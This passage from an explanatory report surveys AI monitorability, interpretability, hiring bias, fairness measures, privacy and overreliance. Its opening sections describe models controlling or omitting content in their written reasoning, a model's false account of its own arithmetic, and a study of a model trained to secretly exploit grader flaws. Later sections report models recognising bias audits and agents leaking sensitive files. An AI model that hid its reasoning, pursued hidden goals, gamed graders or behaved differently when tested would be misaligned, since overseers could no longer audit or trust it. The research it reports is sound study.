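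Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. Cheng also reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist. A model with that ability could more easily leave something out. OpenAI is reportedly using a technique named recurrent depth, which lets a model repeat some of its internal calculation before writing anything, so more of the work may be missing from the written reasoning. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, this had not caused visible problems in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute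 expected.

Ordinary users see less of the evidence than these researchers do. Companies often show them a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, partly because raw reasoning can contain unsuitable material that developers have good reason not to remove through training. A physician who reads "checked the patient's allergies" in such a summary is reading a description of a text that may itself be incomplete, which is no substitute for looking at the allergy list.

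### Inspecting a model's internals

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, try to avoid relying on what a model writes about itself. As a model processes text, it produces millions of intermediate numbers called activations. A researcher can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher changes the activations and checks whether the output changes as expected. The switches that Nguyen and colleagues used to locate the decision to answer or abstain were this kind of intervention.

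Inspecting a model's internal computation can show that its explanation of how it reached an answer is false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people, but learned to do addition in some other way.

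In the same research, the team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an hour-long consultation contains thousands. The traces also covered only part of the calculation, so an auditor who found no sign of a given bias could not rule it out.

An auditor can still learn a lot by combining inspection with other evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. The experiment cannot show how much inspection contributed,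 because there were only four teams and the successful ones had both kinds of access. It does suggest that auditors should negotiate for more access than customers get.

Inspecting a model's internals cannot yet give a user a readable explanation of why a particular sentence is in a note, but it might warn them about statements the model had little basis for. Nguyen and colleagues' program read a model's activations and improved the model's choices about when to abstain, and a similar program could flag such statements in a draft. The physician would not need to understand the activations, but somebody would have to test how often the program missed an invented allergy, and whether physicians stopped checking the statements it did not flag.

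## Bias and fairness

An applicant's race can affect a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its interview decision when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, yet mentioned neither in its written reasoning. An auditor has to find this kind of bias by comparing decisions about people who differ only in the characteristic in question, because it can't be detected by reading explanations one at a time.

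Auditors look for both stereotyped content and unequal decisions. Stereotyped content portrays groups differently. For example, a UNESCO report cited in *Reinforcing intensive motherhood* found that language models linked women with "home" and "children", and men with "business" and "careers". An unequal decision gives someone a worse outcome because of their group, such as a lower salary or no interview. A model may show either bias without the other, such as by praising all applicants in the same words but still ranking women lower.

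### How bias enters a system

Bias can start in the training data. US census figures show no systematic age difference between working women and men, but *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that nearly 1.4 million online images and videos present women as younger. Nine language models trained on internet text made the same association. When ChatGPT wrote 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names, it made the women on average 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them almost a year less experience.

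ChatGPT gave higher résumé scores to older applicants, and the highest to older men. The stereotype in the online content also appeared in scores that an employer might use. Among young applicants, men scored lower than women. The study cannot prove that online material caused ChatGPT's bias, because nobody retrained the model on different data to see whether it disappeared.

Human ratings can add bias later in training. Developers often use them to build a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer and scores the main model's output. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on mainstream English and on the same texts translated into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. The reward models picked the preferred answer about 4 percentage points less often on the translated texts, and the drop was statistically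 significant for 12 of the models. In one example, where a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher in the translated version. The translations were made by software, and speakers had rated one tool's output as only moderately natural, so odd phrasing may explain part of the drop.

A biased reward model does not always produce a biased chatbot. According to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), one reward model scored an identical answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. This bonus has no effect under a common training method that only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the group in the prompt, and training on those scores teaches a chatbot to treat groups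 differently.

The prompt can introduce bias even when the model stays the same. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that job advertisements with assertive wording lowered six models' scores for female candidates, while wording about cooperation partly reversed the effect. The explicit label for the candidate's group was the main cause, so the effect may be weaker on real résumés, which seldom include them.

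Finally, a score's effect depends on how someone turns it into a decision. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested whether surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes affected scores. They found no statistically significant effect overall, but some individual scores differed sharply. For the same IT résumé, one model gave "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 points and "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is in the disadvantaged group, 55. Only Duraisamy would get an interview with a cutoff of 73, which best matched that model's yes-or-no decisions, but both would with a cutoff of 50. Other gaps ran the opposite way, so this one may reflect erratic scoring more than caste bias, but with the higher cutoff Nadar would lose the interview whatever the cause.

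### Three measures of fairness

A system has equal selection rates if it accepts the same share of each group. It has equal error rates if it rejects the same share of qualified people and accepts the same share of unqualified people in each group. It has equal precision if the people it accepts are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. In group A 50 are qualified, and in group B 20 are, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. The system accepts 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in each group, so its error rates are the same for both groups.

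The system accepts 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from group A, so its precision is 80%. It accepts 16 qualified people and 16 of the 80 unqualified people from group B, so its precision there is 50%. The selection rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 32% for group B. The system makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but group B has more unqualified people whom it could accept by mistake.

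In general, if b is the base rate, t the share of qualified people accepted and f the share of unqualified people accepted, then

precision = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a hiring system accepts the same proportion of qualified applicants from two groups, and the same proportion of unqualified applicants. If one group has a higher proportion of qualified applicants, the system's precision, meaning the proportion of accepted applicants who are qualified, must differ between the groups unless it never accepts an unqualified person. The employer could equalise another measure by treating one group differently.

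| Group and rule | Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted | Selection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% | 80% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32% | 50% |
| Group B, same precision as A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, same selection rate as A | 20 of 20 (100%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 50% | 40% |

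The last row is the best case for equal selection rates, since it assumes that the system finds every qualified person in group B. An employer could equalise both selection rates and precision by accepting 25 people from each group, 20 of them qualified. But then a qualified person would have a 40% chance of being accepted in group A and a 100% chance in group B. Equal selection rates and equal error rates are compatible only if the system accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would.

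Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that common fairness criteria conflict when base rates differ between groups. Kleinberg and co-authors proved a closely related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high-risk about twice as often as white people. The software's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

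Base rates can reflect bias. If an employer calls people "qualified" when past managers rated similar workers highly, and those managers underrated group B, the true gap is smaller than the recorded 50% against 20%. The mathematical conflict still holds for the recorded figures, but equal precision becomes a less convincing goal because it relies on the managers' ratings.

### What audits of hiring found

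Most hiring audits avoid this conflict by giving a model résumés with identical qualifications but different names, so the name should make no difference on any of the three measures. This design isolates the effect of the name, but it would miss a rule that applies equally to everyone yet still excludes more of one group, such as a penalty for career breaks.

Earlier audits found large gaps in favour of White applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that when Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that match résumés to job descriptions in 2024, the models preferred White-associated names to Black-associated ones in 85% of tests. Chatbots have since moved in the opposite direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs and asked for a yes-or-no decision on each applicant.

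GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted the White-named applicant and rejected the Black-named one in 953 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

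In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. But models can recognise an audit. When four applications were identical except for the name, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked about the purpose, they usually called it a test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also had the models rank candidates of varying quality and balanced the names across many rankings, which hid the comparison. In these rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured.

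Asking models to estimate salaries can still reveal bias against women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The versions also contained stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman, so the researchers repeated the test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions. Four of the models acted as ordinary recruiters, and in three of them the male name, title and pronouns alone still raised the estimate. Where this effect was clear, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

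These audits are compatible, because a model may invite women to interviews slightly more often and still suggest lower pay for them. A biased model can also be an improvement on human recruiters. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study in which automated screening cut the gap between men and women in interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with human screening. An employer would have to measure its own recruiters' decisions to know whether a model is fairer than they are.

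### Whether people correct a biased model

In a 2024 survey, only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University tested whether human review removes a model's bias. They recruited people online to screen applicants for eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher. They had usable data from 528 participants.

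In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to White men and two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Other people had rated these four work histories as about equally good. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore chosen both applicants from one group and one from the other.

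Participants completed the first round without AI. In the next three, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers simulated the AI, basing the moderate bias on how real models had ranked such résumés. The severe version recommended every qualified applicant from one group and none from the other. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White than non-White applicants, across 1,526 usable rounds.

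| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-White applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour non-White applicants | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations almost completely. Even people who called the recommendations poor were much less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured non-White applicants. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant mostly resisted severe bias when it matched familiar stereotypes, but not when it reversed them.

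Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening. Their choices were about 13% less stereotypical, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so using the test to train recruiters is at best a promising idea.

The experiment shows that human review can pass on a model's bias almost unchanged, probably in part because of automation bias. It may overstate the effect for experienced recruiters, because the participants had little time and nothing at stake. The qualified applicants were also about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and no single choice was clearly wrong. Biased screening can go unnoticed in practice for the same reason, since each decision looks defensible and the pattern appears only in the totals.

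### What the responses achieved

Changes in training probably explain much of the shift that Gao and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and later models. Several of the later models favoured the opposite group, which is also unequal treatment. Companies rarely publish enough about their training to show which change had which effect.

Employers can delete names from the data a model sees, but other details may reveal the same information. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added an alumni group from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Several models then favoured the applicants from the historically Black universities.

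Instructions not to discriminate are easy to add to a prompt, and they nearly eliminated bias in simple hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture. With the same instructions against bias, gaps in interview rates reached 12%, always in favour of Black or female candidates. When the prompt included text from Meta's careers page, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9%. Asking the models to reason first removed that gap, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer would therefore have to test its exact prompt and retest it after every edit.

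Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models' internals. They averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and, separately, over texts about White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in which the model represents race. If the averages lie at 2 and 6 along that direction, the method moves every activation to the midpoint, 4, and leaves the rest of it unchanged, so that later steps can make less use of the difference. They did the same for sex.

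This cut the gaps in four open models to below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%. It also worked when the university was the only clue to race. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. An employer that rents a model cannot usually make this change, though the developer could. The method also needs a direction for each characteristic, and the experiments compared only Black with White and male with female.

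Audits reduce bias only if someone acts on the findings. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but Wilson and Caliskan note in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025) that few other places have such laws. Lawsuits may give employers and vendors another reason to test for bias. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

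An audit is most useful when it tests the whole process an employer uses, including the prompt, the cutoff and the order of the candidates. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés at a time, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Running every comparison in both orders would expose this effect. Audits of real applicants also require data about each applicant's demographic group, which can conflict with privacy.

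Involving the people affected is the least tested response to bias. Mire and colleagues want developers to ask speakers of African American Language how models should respond to them. A model that answers in mainstream English may seem to correct the user, while one that imitates the dialect may seem to mock them. No benchmark can determine which style these speakers prefer, so asking them is the obvious method. But Mire and colleagues leave this to future work, and their study gives no evidence on whether consultation would reduce the errors they measured.

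### Who should choose the measure

The three fairness measures protect different interests. An employer may prefer equal precision, because it wants the people it accepts from each group to be equally likely to be qualified. A qualified applicant has more reason to care about error rates, since these determine the chance of a wrongful rejection. A community that employers have long excluded may care most about selection rates. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding whose interests come first when they conflict, and technical skill gives developers no special authority to decide that.

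The case for letting developers and employers choose the fairness measure is that they know the system and can calculate the trade-offs of each option. But they may choose whichever measure makes their product look fair. The maker of COMPAS defended it with the measure on which it did well.

Lawmakers can prevent that by setting one rule for everyone. Under American guidelines from 1978, regulators generally treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. In the example above, group B's rate of 32% is 64% of group A's, so the system would fail this test despite having equal error rates. New York's audits also compare selection rates. Ziems and colleagues warn that laws may reflect the dominant views, miss the details of real use and fall behind the technology.

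Advocates of human-centred AI want users and other affected people to take a central part in building and evaluating systems. These people may know about harms that developers overlook, and they have to live with the errors. But they also disagree. A qualified applicant from one group and an unqualified applicant from another want different hiring rules, and the dozen volunteers who attend a workshop have no mandate to speak for either group. An employer could also consult people only to make an earlier decision look legitimate.

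The law could sensibly set minimum standards and require employers to publish all three measures. Affected people should help decide which errors matter most before an employer buys a system, and applicants should be able to contest decisions afterwards. The employer would still choose within those limits but would have to defend its choice in public. In the example, it would have to explain why it gave qualified people in both groups the same 80% chance when this meant accepting far fewer people from group B.

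## Privacy and control over personal data

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued that a flow of personal information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a clinic, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary. Whether an auditor wrongs job applicants by recording their race and sex therefore depends partly on who receives the information and why.

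*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) divides a norm for sharing personal information into five parts: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as consent or notice. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow of information into a violation.

### A health question typed into a chatbot

An employee might ask a chatbot whether an antidepressant could be making them tired at work. To get an answer, the employee shares personal health information with the chatbot's provider. If the provider then trains a model on the chat, contractors may read it and a later model may repeat parts of it to strangers. If the employee sues over a dismissal, the employer's lawyers could legally compel disclosure of the chat.

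A physician could not freely pass on a patient's health question, but American medical privacy law generally does not cover consumer chatbots. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) warns that users may wrongly expect the protection a therapist would give them. A provider could reply that a chatbot is more like a search engine, and that users accepted terms that mentioned model training.

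Chatbots are too new to have firm norms, so contextual integrity does not settle this dispute by itself. Nissenbaum presumes that existing norms are right unless a new practice serves the setting's purposes better. Training on health chats might improve answers for later users, but people who fear exposure may stop asking about their health, so the provider should at least get clear consent. Disclosure in court is easier to defend if the employee has made their own health an issue in the case, since a court could then also obtain their medical records.

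### Memorised training data

Training makes a model more likely to produce each passage in its training data, and it may end up able to reproduce some of them. Output that matches a training passage does not prove memorisation, since a good model can also predict how a sentence continues. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the open model OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 from entries written later.

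Given the start of a training passage, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens verbatim 0.74% of the time, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.04%. It reproduced the next ten tokens 7.54% of the time, but about a quarter of those matches could be guesses.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) found in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* that Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, reproduced 13.6% of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from its training data. The smallest model in the same family reproduced 2.7%. Such details are short but often hard to guess, although some of the email addresses may have been guessable from a name and an employer.

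A low average privacy risk can also hide a much greater risk to some people. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit that tested whether an attacker could tell whose data the developers of medical imaging models had used. The attack barely beat chance overall but was almost perfect for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

### Traits inferred from ordinary text

A system can also work out things a person never said. Wang and colleagues had Claude play 240 users in mental-health chats, with profiles from an American health survey and instructions to treat personal details as private by default. They then used a separate model to try to infer 21 attributes from each chat, including age, occupation and use of medication. It could recover 33% to 41% of each profile, and its first guesses were right 76.5% of the time.

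All but one of the simulated chats exposed a sensitive mental-health attribute, which is unsurprising given the subject. More worryingly, exposure was not concentrated in the longer chats or among the most distressed users. Real users may reveal more or less than simulated ones, although the simulated users disclosed about as much overall as people in real counselling transcripts.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the real ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Even after they removed messages in which users described their own demographics, an open model could often infer country and gender. But it relied on stereotypes, such as the assumption that technical questions come from men. It misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over.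 Advertisers who used such guesses would expose some users' personal information and misjudge other users.

Removing names from personal data gives limited protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) showed that AI agents could often identify the person behind an online profile after the researchers had removed direct identifiers. The people in the main test had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so more careful users are probably harder to identify.

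### Stored conversations

Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages that users donated. Half of the users had disclosed some within the first 14% of their message history. Providers may keep such logs for years, share them with researchers or use them for advertising.

Courts can also override a provider's promises. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts, including temporary chats, until September. The court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Zaman and Garimella's results show that removing these details does not fully protect users. The users had nothing to do with the lawsuit, so this disclosure is much harder to justify than disclosure in the employee's own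 case.

### Agents with access to mail, files and memory

In one test in *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recruiter asked an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent found a sensitive background check among the files and included it in the update, although nobody had asked for the check or attacked the system.

Guo and colleagues gave 12 agents 936 tasks of this kind. On a single run, the agents leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of the tasks. The researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The differences between agents are more informative. All 12 completed at least 93% of the tasks, so an agent's ability to complete tasks is a poor guide to how well it protects information. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks with one company's agent software and 43.6% with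 another's.

On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences but only 17.1% of credit-card details. They were better at protecting information that is sensitive almost everywhere than at judging what a particular recipient should see, which is what contextual integrity requires. In *Capable but Careless*, a similar stress test, Goel and Gurevych (2026) cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points with three simple safeguards, and the agents also became more useful. Requiring the user's approval before an agent sends a message may also help, if the user reads the message.

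Long-term memory makes the problem worse, because an agent can bring up something the user said months ago. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) had an agent write messages with each of five memory systems. It disclosed something inappropriate in 58% to 72% of tasks, compared with 3% without memory. For one system, they added a filter that passed on sensitive memories only when the task clearly needed them. Leaks fell from 58% to 32% of tasks, while the share of helpful answers fell from 75% to 70%.

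Users also had little success changing what the systems remembered. The best system carried out 47% of deletion requests, three carried out none, and no system made more than 4% of the requested corrections. Some products have deletion features that the researchers' set-up did not use, so these figures may understate what customers can do. Even the best system kept "deleted" memories in a raw log and only hid them from searches.

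### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except for one person's data, M the training process, which involves chance, and S any set of models that it might produce. Training is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

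A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and δ (delta) allows for a tiny chance that the limit fails. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and somebody thinks there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that a patient has depression. The patient's record can change those odds by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so it can raise them to at most about 2.7 to 1, a probability of about 73%.

It could rise further because of other people's records. If the training data show that depression is common among people of the patient's age and occupation, anyone can infer that the patient may have depression, whether or not the patient's own records were included. Differential privacy limits memorisation but does little to prevent such inferences. It also does not restrict what an agent does with a user's mail.

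To train a model with differential privacy, developers cap the influence of each training example on each update and add random noise. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model, this way from the start, with a privacy loss (ε) of at most 2. At that level, someone who saw a 50% chance that a given passage was in the training data could become at most 88% sure after examining the model. Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation.

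The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not individual people. For someone who appears in ten sequences, the limit on the odds is e^20, or about 485 million, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. The actual risk may be much lower than this limit allows.

| Model | Trivia questions answered correctly | Easy science questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B (private) | 11.2% | 51.8% |
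| Gemma 3 1B (not private) | 39.8% | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 1.5B (not private, from 2019) | 6.0% | 51.1% |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy does not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also used a newer training recipe. But in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that differential privacy reduced accuracy when they trained copies of the same model with and without it. They trained the copies on new Wikipedia articles, then asked them to write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct without differential privacy and 31.6% were correct with an ε of 8. The noise that differential privacy adds during training spreads probability across more possible words, including false ones, so the model tends to make up details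 it failed to learn instead of leaving them out.

Some of this burden may be unnecessary. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that private training protects against an attacker who holds the model's parameters, whereas users of most commercial products see only the model's outputs. A hospital could also limit the burden by applying differential privacy only when it adapts an existing model to its own records. That would protect its patients' records but not erase anything the model had memorised earlier.

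### What users can control

The table describes policies that OpenAI and Google published in 2025, which may have changed since.

| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of training | Training on future chats | The stored chats, and models already trained on earlier ones |
| Deleting a chat | Anyone finding it in the user's account | Copies at OpenAI for up to 30 days; chats that Google's human reviewers had seen, for up to three years |
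| Temporary chat | Use of the chat for training or the chatbot's memory | A copy for up to 30 days at OpenAI or 72 hours at Google |
| Processing on the device | The provider receiving the text | Anyone with access to the device; usually a less capable model |

Default settings matter because many people never change them. In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer products whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to yes. Allowing training also extended storage from 30 days to five years, so anyone who accepted without reading agreed to both the training and the longer storage.

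Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that clearer policies cannot fix this kind of consent, because it assumes people can understand everything relevant when they choose. Users of temporary chats in early 2025 could hardly have foreseen a court order in a copyright case that did not involve them. Nissenbaum wanted rules for each context on what companies may collect and share. For health chats, a rule could forbid companies from training on them without separate consent, which would protect people who never open their privacy settings.

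On-device processing is the strongest of the four controls, because a provider cannot train on, leak or hand over text it never received. A hospital can get a similar benefit by running an open model on its own servers, but it then has to secure the recordings itself.

### Why deletion from a trained model is hard

A provider can delete a stored chat, but this does not remove the chat's effect on a model already trained on it, because each training passage slightly changes many parameters that other passages also change. The only sure way to remove that effect is to retrain the model without the data, which is too expensive to do for every request. Developers usually leave the data out of the next model instead. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data among several smaller models so that deleting data would require retraining only one of them, but splitting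 can reduce accuracy.

Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted text, or block that text in its output. Neither proves that the information is gone from the model. Cooper and colleagues found that, by their test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, so an inspector who relied on such attempts would miss most of what the model had memorised.

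European law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, but it is often unclear whether a model's parameters count as personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board told regulators to decide case by case. People who object to the use of their data therefore need a way to do so before training starts. An opt-out lets a chatbot's users do this, but usually not people whose details the developer collected from the web.

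## Why people accept wrong answers from AI

People can be quick to accept a chatbot's answers, even wrong ones. This overreliance defeats the purpose of having a person check the output. People also make the opposite mistake, underreliance, and reject advice that is right. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions because they prefer their own first impressions. Some critics conclude that adding a human reviewer to a good system can make it worse.

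Discouraging people from accepting wrong advice can easily lead them to reject right advice too. If a warning makes physicians doubt everything an AI tells them, they will accept fewer wrong diagnoses but also reject more right ones. Researchers therefore aim for appropriate reliance, in which people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured this and concluded that people's stated trust in a system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately.

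### Two rates that overall accuracy can hide

Suppose a physician diagnoses 100 patients, then sees an AI's diagnosis for each one and may change their own. The physician's first diagnosis is right for 70 patients, and the AI's is right for 80. Both are right for 60 patients, only the AI for 20, only the physician for 10, and neither for 10.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates for such disagreements in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). The switching rate, which researchers call relative AI reliance, is how often people change to the AI's answer when they started wrong and the AI was right. The resistance rate, or relative self-reliance, is how often people keep their own answer when they started right and the AI was wrong. The table assumes that the physician never changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

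| What the physician does when the AI disagrees | Switching rate | Resistance rate | Patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignores the AI | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 75 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 80 |
| Weighs each case, with some success | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 80 |
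| Weighs each case perfectly | 20 of 20 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 90 |

The physician who always accepts the AI's answer and the one who can partly tell good advice from bad both get 80 diagnoses right. The second switches to the AI's answer in 70% of cases when it is right and in 40% when it is wrong. If the AI broke down and all its advice were wrong, but these rates stayed the same, the first physician would get every diagnosis wrong. The second would still get 42 right by keeping 60% of the 70 first answers that were correct.

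To calculate these rates, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer first. Answering first may make people more careful. Chatbots usually answer before the user has written down an opinion, so overreliance may be worse in everyday use than in these experiments.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the switching rate compared with explanations based on features, but lowered the resistance rate compared with no explanation. Both estimates were very imprecise. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations in ordinary language improved people's use of advice by 2 to 4 percentage points overall. But like the heat maps on X-rays, these explanations did little to expose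 errors. People overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of trials with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Effort, stakes and experience

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, explain overreliance on AI with a psychological theory that distinguishes fast thinking, based on habits and rules of thumb, from slow analysis. Analysing every recommendation takes effort, so people form a general impression of how good the AI is and rely on that instead. An explanation can strengthen this habit if people treat its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

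People make more effort when a mistake would have consequences for them. For example, according to Raees and Papangelis, people are less likely to accept bad advice when writing an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet. People also rely more on AI when a task is difficult and they lack expertise, which is when they are least able to notice an error.

Experienced people are less likely to accept wrong answers from AI, but they still sometimes do. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses an experiment, published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all the radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

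### Physicians with a partly wrong chatbot

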